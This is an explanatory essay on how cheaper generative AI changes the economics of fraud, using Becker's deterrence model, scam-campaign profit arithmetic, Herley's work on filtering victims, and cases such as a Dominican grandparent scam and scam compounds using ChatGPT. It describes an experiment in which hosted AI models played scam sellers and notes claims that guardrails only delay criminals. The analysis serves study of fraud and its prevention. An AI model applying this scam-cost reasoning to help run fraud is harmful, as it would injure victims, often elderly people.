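# How cheaper generative AI changes the economics of fraud and deterrence

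## How a fraud pays, and how punishment enters the calculation

Fraud is deception for gain. A scam is a fraud that tricks the victim into handing over money or access, such as a call from someone posing as the victim's bank. A false tax return is fraud but not a scam. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, can now do much of the writing, translating and impersonating that people used to do in scams. Economists treat fraud much like any other work, which people take up when it pays better than their alternatives, after allowing for the risk of punishment. Deterrence is the restraining effect of that risk. The effect of cheaper AI on this calculation depends on scammers' other costs and on how much the risk of punishment deterred them to begin with.

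### One scam, from the list to the laundered cash

In a grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble and asks for cash. An FBI affidavit filed with the Justice Department's *Government's Motion for Detention* (2025) describes one such business in unusual detail, because investigators had the operators' messages. The business ran call centres in two cities in the Dominican Republic, mostly in ordinary houses, and its staff phoned elderly people in the United States.

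The operators first bought contact lists of elderly Americans from local dealers, who got them from the dark web (a part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach). They then sorted the lists by region in commercial telemarketing software. In an unrelated case, the Justice Department charged a man with conspiracy over the sale of a similar database, covering more than seven million older Americans, to lottery scammers.

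Managers gave the staff a script. "Openers" pretended to be the victim's grandchild, and "closers" pretended to be the grandchild's lawyer and told the victim how to deliver the money. The conversations took the most labour because they needed English speakers working live. The operators paid the staff a percentage of what they brought in and kept a running scoreboard of their earnings. Victims who paid often heard from the callers again, sometimes two or three more times, according to the Justice Department's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (2026).

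"Runners" in the United States then collected the cash, usually by sending unwitting rideshare drivers to the victim's door for a package, and kept about 15% of it. To launder the money, the operators used a money transmitter, who supplied bank accounts in the names of purported businesses and charged 8% to move the money to the Dominican Republic. These last steps make up the cash-out, which turns stolen money into funds that the fraudster can keep. If the 8% came off what the runners passed on, about 78 cents of each stolen dollar reached the operators, who still had to pay the callers.

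Investigators identified over 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and more than $5 million in losses. That is roughly $12,500 a victim.

The ring probably did all of this without AI. The Maine Wire's *Feds Bust Dominican Republic-Based Fraud Ring Targeting Grandparents in New England, Nationwide* (2025) reports that the authorities did not believe the callers had used AI to simulate American accents or relatives' voices, though they warned that it could make such scams more effective. The case therefore serves as a baseline for asking which of those costs AI would have reduced.

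*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a network in Cambodia whose accounts the company banned. OpenAI divides a scam into the ping (outreach), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (extracting money). The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets, invent dating profiles and investment experts, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. It also used ChatGPT for office work, such as staff announcements and records of workers' debts. An earlier review, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), found that most of the scammers the company had caught were fitting AI into schemes they already ran, and that most of their requests were for simple things like translation.

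Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025), in *ScamGPT*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describe generative AI in similar terms, as a "force multiplier" for existing tactics. They put more weight on what is new. Voice-cloning apps can make a passable copy of a person's voice from a few minutes of audio, which opens the way to fake kidnapping calls, and smooth translation brings speakers of other languages within reach. Set against the Dominican business, the evidence looks like this:

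| Input | In the grandparent scam | Effect of generative AI on its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contact lists | Bought from dealers | Small, since dealers already sell in bulk; AI can speed up research on chosen targets |
| Messages | A written script | Large cut, above all across languages |
| Fake identity | Staff acting as grandchild and lawyer | Large cut: cloned voices, invented profiles, forged documents |
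| Conversation | English speakers on commission | Partial cut: AI drafts and translates replies, but the networks OpenAI banned still had staff |
| Payment route | Runners, at about 15% | Little or none |
| Laundering | Money transmitter, at 8% | Little or none |

The evidence for the last two rows is thinner than for the others. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, and launderers have little reason to use them. Still, the fees in the Dominican case paid for a person near the victim's home, a bank account in a company's name and cash at the other end, none of which a text or voice generator can supply.

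### Becker's model

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the standard account of how punishment weighs against such takings in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Utility is the economist's term for how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. The expected utility of an offence is:

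**EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)**

- EU is the expected utility of the offence.
- p is the probability of conviction.
- Y is the offender's income from the offence, counting any psychological reward as well as money.
- f is the punishment, converted into money.
- U is the function that turns an amount of money into utility for this particular person.

The offender ends up with Y − f with probability p, and with all of Y otherwise. For a fine, f is the amount. For a prison sentence, Becker calculates f by adding the offender's lost earnings to the value the offender puts on lost consumption and freedom, discounting later years. The same sentence therefore generally means a larger f for someone who could earn more outside prison. One man in the Dominican case received 48 months. If he valued each lost year at $50,000, his f would be $200,000 before discounting.

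Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. The effect of a small rise in p is U(Y − f) − U(Y), which is negative because being punished is worse than going unpunished. The effect of a small rise in f is −pU′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more dollar. Because this effect is proportional to p, a heavier sentence deters very little when the chance of receiving it is close to zero.

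Criminologists call p the certainty of punishment and f its severity. Their product, pf, is the expected penalty. Suppose one country convicts 1% of offenders and imposes a punishment worth $200,000, while another convicts 10% and imposes one worth $20,000. The expected penalty is $2,000 in both, and anyone who cares only about average income will find the two equally off-putting. Other people will not, and Becker shows why by comparing two quantities:

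**[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f** and **U′(Y − f)**

The left-hand term is the average utility lost per dollar of punishment, and it governs the response to certainty. The right-hand term is the value of a dollar to someone already punished, and it governs the response to severity. For a person who likes risk, each extra dollar is worth more than the one before, so the average is larger and certainty deters more. For a person who dislikes risk, the average is smaller and severity deters more.

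Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty matters more than severity, and concluded that offenders must like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. The conclusion holds only if offenders weigh things up in roughly this way. Offenders who gave no thought at all to sentence lengths would produce the same pattern, whatever their taste for risk. (Becker went on to ask what mix of certainty and severity a government should choose, which is the theory of optimal penalties.)

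In Becker's account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. If cheap AI lowers the cost of running a scam, it should therefore lead some people to become fraudsters. This would enlarge the offender pool, the set of people able and willing to commit fraud at current costs and returns. The size of the increase also depends on legal earnings and people's willingness to break the law, which Becker includes in his function for the number of offences. If those factors leave few people close to committing fraud, even a large fall in cost will add few fraudsters.

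### Offenders who do not calculate

Becker said his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke went further and built their theory around the limits on offenders' knowledge and reasoning. They sketched the idea in *Modeling Offenders' Decisions* (Clarke and Cornish, 1985), which treats crime as the outcome of broadly rational choices. *The Reasoning Criminal* (Cornish and Clarke, 2017), a collection first published in 1986, describes offenders as people who seek a benefit and make real choices, but with limited time, ability and information.

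Because offenders have limited information, the p that affects their decisions is the probability of punishment they believe they face. Doubling the conviction rate won't deter anyone who doesn't notice the change. OpenAI's 2025 review describes a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, where some operators asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for running online scams. This suggests that they were thinking about punishment but had started the work without knowing the penalties.

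Opportunity matters as much as incentive in this account. Cornish and Clarke separate the decision to become involved in a kind of crime, which may take months and draws on a person's whole situation, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which is often quick and depends on what is in front of the offender. In *Understanding crime displacement* (1987), they call the opportunities, costs and benefits that go with each kind of crime its "choice-structuring properties". They use the idea to analyse displacement, the shift of crime to another method, target or place when one is blocked. Smith points out in *Rational Choice* that not every offender has the nerve, intelligence or skill for every crime. The Dominican operators, for example, had to hire people with a fluent phone manner in English, a skill that AI translation and voice software now partly replace.

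Offenders may also act out of habit. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Cornish borrowed the notion of a script from cognitive science, where it means a mental routine (not the text a caller reads out). Most people have a restaurant script that lets them enter, order, eat and pay without planning each step. Professional car thieves have one that runs from the theft through concealment and disguise to marketing and disposal, and with practice they follow it with little thought. An experienced offender is therefore unlikely to work out the expected penalty afresh each time, and may go on for a while after the odds have changed. Cornish was mainly interested in breaking a crime into stages to show where somebody could interrupt it. A scam that needs a runner and a bank account offers more such places than the phone call alone.

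Cornish and Clarke themselves concluded that expected utility, the basis of Becker's model, fails to capture how offenders think. *Uncertainty and heuristics in offender decision-making* (2022) reaches the same conclusion, particularly for offenders with a drug addiction. Most of this evidence, however, comes from burglars, robbers, shoplifters and drug users. A fraud business that sorts its prospects by region, ranks its sales staff and pays fixed rates for collection and money transfer looks more like a firm than like a burglar. Expected profit probably describes fairly well how its operators decide, but it is a poorer description of how a 27-year-old runner who wants cash this week decides.

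### Three ways punishment reduces crime

General deterrence is the effect of the threat of punishment on everyone who might offend. Specific deterrence is the effect of punishment on the later behaviour of the person punished. Incapacitation does not depend on anyone's calculation, because an offender in prison cannot offend outside it. Becker mentions incapacitation as a reason why switching from fines to prison would reduce crime, at least for a time.

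Specific deterrence, incapacitation and general deterrence do not always occur together, and the Dominican case offers limited evidence on the first two. Prosecutors said that several defendants kept taking part in the scheme after facing state charges over particular victims. If so, the charges did not deter them, although a charge is much milder than a sentence. In September 2022 police in Attleboro, Massachusetts, arrested a runner who had come for a parcel of cash. According to the affidavit, the leader promptly had an associate send two relatives to collect it. Arresting the managers should disrupt the business more than arresting a runner, who can be replaced within days. Four defendants, including the leader, have pleaded guilty, and a fifth, who ran his own call centre, is serving 48 months. Two of the thirteen defendants are still at large. Case files cannot show general deterrence,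 because people who are deterred from fraud never appear in them.

### The arithmetic of a campaign

Becker's equation describes one offence. Scammers mostly work in campaigns, where a campaign is one run of a scam against many people, with its own costs, takings and risk. Its profit is:

**profit = n(r × v × k − c) − F − p × S**

An example campaign illustrates the symbols with numbers. All of them are invented except the $500, which is the median loss among American scam victims in Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a national survey.

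| Symbol | Meaning | Invented base example |
|---|---|---|
| n | People contacted | 100,000 |
| r | Conversion rate: the share of them who lose money | 0.05% |
| v | Average loss per victim | $500 |
| k | Share the fraudster keeps after cash-out | 0.6 |
| c | Cost per contact, labour included | $0.05 |
| F | Fixed cost of setting up | $2,000 |
| p | Probability of punishment for the campaign | 1% |
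| S | Cost of that punishment to the offender, in money | $200,000 |

Of 100,000 people contacted, 50 pay. They lose $25,000 in total, of which the fraudster keeps $15,000 after cash-out. Contacting everybody costs $5,000 and setting up costs $2,000. The expected penalty is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, which leaves a profit of $6,000.

The campaign brings in 15 cents and spends 5 cents per person contacted. Generative AI most directly lowers the 5 cents, as well as F where it replaces the work of building websites and fake profiles. It may also raise r by making the approach more convincing, but that is an empirical question. The term k includes the runners and the money transmitter.

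The formula counts money instead of utility, so it assumes a risk-neutral fraudster. One who enjoys risk would value the same campaign at more than $6,000. The formula also applies p to the whole campaign, whereas Becker applies it to each offence. With 50 victims, the expected penalty is $40 per victim, and it would be lower if the campaign defrauded more people without drawing more police attention.

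Callers on commission don't fit neatly into c, because their pay depends on takings and not on the number of calls. Their pay can be included by averaging it over all contacts. A 10% commission on the $25,000 would add up to 2.5 cents a contact, half of the base figure. An operator who replaces these callers with software keeps more of the takings from each success but saves nothing on failed calls.

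Using the median loss of $500 makes the example a modest one. The mean in Gallup's survey was much higher, at $5,578, because a minority of victims lose tens of thousands of dollars. Strictly, v is a mean, and using the mean would leave the fraudster with about $167,000 from the same 50 victims. The median suits a mass campaign that seeks small sums. The grandparent scam takes $12,500 a victim, so the fraudster can afford to pay for hours of conversation with each person.

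Finally, the $6,000 is not all gain, because the example does not count the operator's own time. By Becker's test, the campaign is worth running only if the operator would bring in less by spending the same weeks on something else. Becker also noted that if fraud is a competitive industry, victims' losses will roughly equal the value of what criminals put in, counting their time, capital, prospective years in prison and a premium for risk. Profits above that level attract newcomers, who chase the same victims until the return on each attempt falls. This fall, known as saturation, appears in the formula as a lower r or a lower v.

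## The case that cheaper AI will multiply fraud

Many police officers, consultants and security researchers expect AI to bring much more fraud. Someone has to write to each target, answer questions and calm doubts, and the cost of that work has limited how many people a scammer can approach. Generative AI now does much of it for very little money. On this view, scammers will approach more people, in more languages and with better disguises, and the profits will draw others into fraud.

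### Two forecasts

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) says that generative AI has "lowered the barriers for entry into fraud". It expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming more available and fraud is easy to get into. It also repeats an estimate from the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as ordinary fraud. INTERPOL made its forecast by asking member countries whether they expected fraud to shrink, level off or increase, and how much harm it would do, then weighting and combining the answers. The forecast therefore summarises what governments expect, and some of them may simply be extending the recent rise, with no particular view about AI.

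The most specific numbers come from Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026) at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. In *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, they estimate that once AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can run scams from start to finish, the cost of running scams and fraud could fall by 90% or more, and successful fraud could at least double.

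They published no model behind either number. They base their timing on two trends. By their measure, agents' abilities have grown tenfold a year since 2024, and open models, which anyone can download and alter, usually match the leading ones within six to 12 months. AI providers' guardrails against misuse (refusals, filters and account bans) would therefore only delay criminals. Wesselink and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that "current models cannot do this quite yet", and expected that within one to two years models would be able to run scams lasting days or weeks.

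Both trends concern what the software can do, but they don't show how much of a scam's cost it would replace. The 90% fall in cost is very unlikely to include cash-out. In the base example above, the fraudster loses $10,000 of the victims' $25,000 to cash-out and spends $7,000 on contacts and setup, so even free software would remove only 41% of the total cost. Also, if scams become ten times cheaper to run but only twice as many succeed, most of the extra attempts must fail.

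INTERPOL had written three months earlier that AI agents can already plan and carry out entire fraud schemes. INTERPOL and BCG disagree less than it appears, because they describe different tasks. INTERPOL describes breaking in, copying files and demanding a ransom, while BCG's main example is a romance scam, which involves persuading someone to fall in love over several weeks.

### The base campaign at half a cent per contact

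The base campaign contacts 100,000 people at 5 cents each and makes $6,000. Suppose AI cuts the cost per contact by 90%, to half a cent, and changes nothing else. Then:

**profit = 100,000 × (0.0005 × $500 × 0.6 − $0.005) − $2,000 − $2,000 = $10,500**

The fraudster is $4,500 better off, but the same 50 people have lost $25,000. Additional victims have to come from people who were not worth contacting before. The fraudster nets $300 from each victim after cash-out, so a contact is profitable when the chance of conversion is greater than the cost per contact divided by $300. Cutting that cost from 5 cents to half a cent lowers the break-even conversion rate from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 60,000.

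Suppose the scammer also has a less promising list of a million people, of whom 1 in 20,000 would pay, and each contact brings in 1.5 cents on average. At the old cost, the scammer would lose $35,000 by working through this list and would leave it alone. At the new cost, the scammer makes $10,000 and another 50 people lose their money, assuming the list needs no further setup and doesn't increase the risk of punishment. Using both lists doubles the number of victims, as in the BCG forecast, but means contacting eleven times as many people. The second list is invented, and nobody knows how many such lists exist.

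Higher profit also makes fraud worthwhile for more people. By Becker's test, considering only money, someone who could earn $8,000 from other work in the same weeks would turn down the original campaign but accept the cheaper one.

### Why a scammer would want fewer replies

The cost per contact is an average, and nearly all of it comes from the few people who reply. An email costs almost nothing to send, but the scammer has to talk to anyone who replies. If 250 of the 100,000 people reply and each conversation takes $20 of labour, the total is the $5,000 of the base example.

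The best-known analysis of this problem is Herley's 2012 Microsoft Research paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Herley found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune, and a further 34% named another West African country. The story is a standing joke, and Herley argues that this helps the scammer. People who have heard it ignore the email, and the few who answer are unusually likely to end up paying. A more believable email would bring more replies and even more victims, but also many people who talk for days and then back out. At the price of human labour, the time spent on these false positives would wipe out the profit.

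The model has three quantities:

- d is the share of the population who are viable, meaning that they would pay if the scammer pursued them.
- G is the net gain from a viable person.
- C is the cost of a false positive.

The scammer cannot see who is viable but can see signs, x, such as a reply to an absurd email. Pursuing a person pays if P(viable | x) × G is greater than P(not viable | x) × C, where P(viable | x) is the probability that somebody showing those signs is viable. Rearranged, the condition is:

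**P(x | viable) / P(x | not viable) > ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)**

The left side is how many times more common the signs are among viable people than among everyone else. The right side is the minimum ratio at which a person is worth pursuing. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is viable and each viable person yields $2,000. If a false positive costs $20, the minimum is 9,999 × $20/$2,000, or about 100, so the scammer should pursue only people whose behaviour is at least 100 times more common among victims than among others. If a false positive costs 20 cents, the minimum is about 1, and even a person with no distinguishing signs is just worth a conversation.

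To see how many victims this adds, one has to know how well the scammer can tell people apart. In Herley's main illustration, the scammer would rank a random viable person above a random other person 90% of the time. Applying that illustration to a population of a million, with 100 viable people in it, gives these results:

| | False positive costs $20 | False positive costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
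| Bar the evidence must clear | About 100 | About 1 |
| Viable people pursued, out of 100 | 5 | 82 |
| False positives pursued | 290 | 182,000 |
| Cost of false positives | $5,800 | $36,400 |
| Gain from victims | $10,400 | $163,600 |
| Profit | $4,600 | $127,200 |

The cost of a failed conversation falls to a hundredth of its previous level, and the number of victims rises sixteenfold. The extra victims were always susceptible, but the cost of finding them among people who would only waste a fraudster's time had protected them.

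Cheap conversation also helps scammers who have little money. Herley considers one with $10,000 who spends $20 an attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Although the business is profitable on average, this scammer has a 60% chance of going broke before finding a first victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 pays for 50,000 tries, and the scammer is practically certain to find a victim before the money runs out.

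However, the commentary *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates to support his explanation of the emails. The crude emails may mostly fail and come from beginners who cannot come up with a better story, in which case they are not evidence that scammers filter on purpose. The arithmetic of false positives would still hold, because it depends only on conversations taking some time or money. Better evidence of deliberate filtering comes from inside the trade.

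That evidence comes from scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run scams full time. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, mostly low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked. It studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the early work of making contact and building trust. Because that work takes so long, operators use the first few conversations to find out a target's job, income and loneliness, and they drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. These questions filter targets as the implausible email does in Herley's account.

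### When software holds the conversation

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, the computer-security specialists Schneier and Raghavan (2023) extended Herley's 2012 argument to AI. They wrote that human scammers are limited by the slow work of talking people into paying, not by a shortage of replies, so better-written opening emails would make little difference. A language model can carry on the whole exchange with thousands of people at once, so the scammer no longer needs to scare off doubters and can use a subtler story that more people would believe. Schneier and Raghavan pictured a world with "a billion, or 10 billion, scammers that never sleep". They even thought the models' tendency to make things up confidently would help, since a scammer has to improvise.

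In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten commercially hosted AI models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which an item is free but the buyer must pay for a delivery that never comes. Running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. The cost per successful payment was under half a cent with the four cheapest models and about 13 cents with the most expensive, while the fee was $35 or $70. At 1.5 cents a conversation and $70 a victim, a scammer who talked to everybody would break even if about 1 person in 4,700 paid, not counting the cost of cashing out.

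Those costs are far below the 20 cents in the table, but they come from an easy test. The buyers were also AI models and knew they were in a simulation, so their payment rates cannot be used to estimate those of real people. Most successful conversations ended by the third or fourth exchange. A real scam would also need a marketplace account that moderators do not delete and a way to move the money, and the test included neither.

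Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automating the conversations in long scams, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models by use. They reported trials in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once, but no scam that ran entirely without people. Senior staff handled the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums, and the insiders did not expect to leave it to software. The interviews ended in 2025 and AI prices have been falling, so the cost comparison may already have changed. Using trafficked workers also makes an operation more vulnerable to the police, because a building full of captives is easier to raid than a rented server. On present evidence, AI has removed most of the cost of conversation from short, cheap scams, but how much it has removed from long ones is uncertain.

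### Languages and tailored approaches

Scammers who work in one language can only reach people who speak it. All 34 of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. One routine use was translation, which let workers approach people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Each added language gives scammers access to another population, including the minority worth targeting. However, INTERPOL reports that scam centres in Southeast Asia increasingly want workers who speak Spanish and Portuguese, which suggests that software cannot yet do everything those workers do.

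Cheap tailoring could matter more than translation. Herley showed that people are safer when they are vulnerable to different tricks. If a scammer with one trick would optimally pursue 34% of the viable people, splitting those people into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different trick, would cut the share to about 2%, because victims would be so rare in each attempt that false positives would swamp them. In his formula, a twentyfold fall in the cost of pursuing each person offsets a twentyfold fall in the density of victims. If AI makes conversations 20 times cheaper and writes the 20 different stories for next to nothing, most of that protection disappears.

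The most narrowly tailored fraud targets one person. Schneier and Raghavan argued that only governments could once afford targeted attacks on individuals, and that language models combined with the personal files sold by data brokers would make such attacks available to anyone. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) includes an economic analysis with a similar conclusion, that the models increase the incentive for both phishing and spear phishing by reducing their costs. Phishing uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or other access, and spear phishing aims such messages at a particular person.

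### False identities and speed

Faking a convincing identity used to take an actor or a forger. INTERPOL reports that criminal marketplaces now sell affordable "synthetic identity kits" with AI-generated video avatars and cloned voices, and that ten seconds of recorded speech can be enough to clone a voice. The saving is large for live impersonation of a real person but smaller for ordinary fake profiles, which were already cheap. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that identities cost $70 to $100 and a ready-made fake investment site a little over $200.

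Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* that AI tools have "slashed the cost of creating convincing deepfakes", meaning fake voices, images and video of real people. The article, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives the writers' own views. It also cites a Europol report of criminals offering $16,000 for a custom deepfake, which is more than the $15,000 that the base campaign takes in. Paying that much makes sense against a company that can wire millions, but much less sense against people who lose $500 each.

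Jagtiani and colleagues are mainly concerned about speed. They write that a traditional wire fraud took two to three days of emails and growing trust, while one using deepfakes often takes under 90 minutes, and some impersonations of executives have produced a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. In the campaign formula, speed could raise k, the share the fraudster keeps, because the money is gone before anyone can freeze it. It also leaves the victim less time to ring a colleague. They cite a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before.

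The article takes its timings from a technical survey of deepfake detection and a consultancy's forecast, not from its own case data. Its recovery rates cover all payment fraud, and it names faster payment systems as one reason for the lost time, so the figures cannot be attributed to AI alone. It also puts the loss in a famous Hong Kong deepfake case at $3.2 million, while the CNN headline in its footnote gives $25 million.

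### What has to stay the same

The arithmetic so far has changed costs and held everything else still. Yet the gain from cheaper contacts in the base campaign is only $4,500, and a moderate change in any one of three other quantities would cancel it:

| Quantity | Base example | Level that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 0.05% | 0.035% |
| Share kept after cash-out | 60% | 42% |
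| Probability of punishment | 1% | 3.25% |

The case depends on the conversion rate not falling much as people receive far more scam attempts. The rate could fall if people grow warier or if rival scammers reach them first, and Schneier and Raghavan expected defences to catch up eventually. It could also rise if AI is more persuasive than the staff it replaces, which would make the case stronger than the base example suggests.

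For fraud to multiply, scammers' capacity to cash out has to grow along with the number of conversations. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scammer with 50 mule accounts to receive stolen money. Some of the apparent victims, 30% in the baseline, are AI agents that try to learn the account details so that banks can close the accounts. Every simulated campaign ended when the accounts ran out. Contacting people eight times faster only made that happen sooner, after about two hours instead of 16. Cutting the scammer's running costs to an eighth raised the average payoff per conversation by 37%, but the scammer then stayed in more conversations with the agents, lost the accounts sooner and got through 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying the average payoff by the number of conversations gives a total that is almost unchanged.

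When the scammer instead reached eight times as many people and the number of agents stayed the same, the total rose about sevenfold, because fewer conversations exposed an account. These results assume that the scammer could not replenish its stock of accounts. Real scammers can pay to recruit more mules, so the simulation shows how cash-out could cancel the gain from cheaper conversation but doesn't establish that it does.

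For fraud to multiply, the probability of punishment also has to stay low. A campaign that contacts eleven times as many people leaves more complaints and bank records, which might make an arrest more likely. Herley treats the risk of being caught online as negligible and costs as the main limit on attackers. If that is right, punishment has never done much to limit these scams, and AI is removing the main restraint on them.

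## The case that cheaper content changes less than expected

Scam messages cost very little even before generative AI. A fraudster could copy one email a million times, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) note in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, that most cybercrime already runs on ready-made scripts, templates and images. If the cost of content never held fraud back, lowering it won't change the real limits. The two that matter most here are the supply of people who will pay and of ways to get the money out. Cormac Herley, whose work on false positives appears above, analysed both with his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio more than ten years before ChatGPT.

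### An overfished sea

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compared phishing to a fishery that anyone may enter. Each boat does best by catching all it can, but the fish can only breed so fast. With enough boats at sea, the whole fleet lands less than a smaller fleet would. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. In phishing, the fish are the dollars that phishers could steal, and the model tracks how that pool shrinks and refills:

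**dX/dt = f(X) − m × H**

- X is the pool of dollars that phishers could steal.
- dX/dt is the rate at which the pool changes.
- f(X) is the rate at which it refills when nobody is stealing.
- H is the harvest, meaning the dollars stolen in each period.
- m is the number of dollars that leave the pool for each dollar stolen.

The value of m is at least 1, and it is higher if victims guard their remaining money more carefully, which is how the model accounts for public wariness. The pool holds steady when H = f(X)/m. More phishing means a smaller pool, so the sustainable harvest depends only on total effort, E. The harvest is zero when nobody phishes, rises to a peak as effort increases, and then falls as phishers empty the pool faster than it refills.

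Nobody can fence off the pool, so nobody has a reason to stop at the peak. A phisher compares the average return on a unit of effort, H(E)/E, with its cost, a, which consists mostly of what the phisher could earn doing something else. While the return is higher than the cost, newcomers keep arriving. Entry stops when:

**H(E)/E = a**

At that point the average phisher earns no more than in another job, which is Becker's result for a competitive criminal industry.

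An invented example shows what cheaper effort does. Suppose that each contact brings in 30 cents, minus one cent for every million contacts that all scammers together make in a month. Entry then stops at these points:

| Cost per contact | Contacts per month | Total takings per month |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 5 million | $1.25 million |
| 20 cents | 10 million | $2 million |
| 15 cents | 15 million | $2.25 million |
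| 10 cents | 20 million | $2 million |
| 5 cents | 25 million | $1.25 million |

If the cost per contact falls from 10 cents to 5, scammers make five million more contacts and steal $750,000 less. Herley and Florêncio reached the same conclusion about phishing, arguing that automation attracts more effort and total takings fall. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley said of automation that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". He and Florêncio read a rising volume of phishing email as a sign of poor returns, much as trawlers sail further when the nearby grounds are empty.

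The top half of the table shows the opposite, with total takings rising by $750,000 when the cost falls from 25 cents to 20. Herley and Florêncio accepted that an industry can settle short of the peak if its costs there would exceed its takings, or if something keeps newcomers out. They thought phishing was past the peak, since the research firm Gartner had estimated that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails. That is good evidence that mass email is past the peak, but weak evidence about a romance scam that takes weeks of a worker's time. If expensive labour has kept scammers short of the peak, cheaper conversation would increase losses under their own model.

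Herley and Florêncio estimated that Americans lost about $61 million a year to phishing, about a fiftieth of Gartner's figure. They reckoned that 0.37% of America's 165 million web users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of those users had their accounts compromised, and that each victim lost $200. One study had counted 113,000 participants in underground chat channels, and an equal split would give each of them about $540. Herley and Florêncio warned that their $61 million estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

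Such poor returns don't necessarily reduce the number of phishers. Stories of easy money attract newcomers who don't know the true earnings, and experienced phishers can make more by selling them tools and services than by phishing. Excitement about AI could therefore increase the number of offenders, even if most recruits earn very little.

### The shortage of mules

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines the second limit, getting the money out. It argues that a thief with a stolen password can move money but can't easily keep it. American rules limit a consumer's liability for electronic bank fraud to $50, and most banks refund the whole loss. Banks can only afford this if they can reverse transfers that need only a password. Otherwise any customer could send money to a second account, claim that a thief had done it, and collect a refund.

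The usual solution is a money mule, someone who receives stolen money in their own bank account and forwards it. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and tries to take the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, but the mule still owes $8,100 after giving back the commission, so the thief has in effect stolen that money from the mule.

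A theft usually uses up a mule, since most mules receive only one transfer. A 2010 Cisco report put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity at up to 10,000 to 1. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days. At that rate, emptying a year's worth of accounts would have taken about 300,000 mules. Sellers offered stolen logins for 5% of the account balance or less, which is consistent with a shortage of people who could empty the accounts.

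Florêncio and Herley compared stolen passwords to a large lake that drains through a narrow pipe of money mules, and asked whether reducing the inflow would reduce the harm. Sceptics about AI make the reverse argument, that increasing the inflow may not increase the harm. If 1,000 mules can each handle one transfer of $9,000, thieves can extract $9 million whether they hold ten thousand passwords or ten million.

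Florêncio and Herley limited their claims to password theft from American consumers, and their argument applies less well to scams. A scam victim does the mule's job by making the payment personally, often in a form the bank can't reverse. In the grandparent scam, victims handed over cash, so the operators still needed runners and a money transmitter but not a new mule for every victim.

Mules also seem easier to find now. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) reports that an Indian government registry has circulated more than two million "first-layer" mule accounts to financial institutions. Criminals have evidently found mules in numbers that Florêncio and Herley thought hard to imagine. But banks now know about those accounts, and criminals must replace the ones that banks close.

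### Six stages in the growth of a cybercrime

Few new kinds of cybercrime grow large. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on cybercrime as entrepreneurship, examines what separates the ones that do. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the same researchers compare cybercriminals to people running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", because they have no outside investors and must pay for growth out of profits. Hughes and colleagues set out the framework as six stages, and generative AI affects some of them far more than others.

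1. *Preconditions.* A scam needs people with money, a way to reach them and a way for them to pay. Telephones, messaging apps and online banking provided all of this before generative AI.
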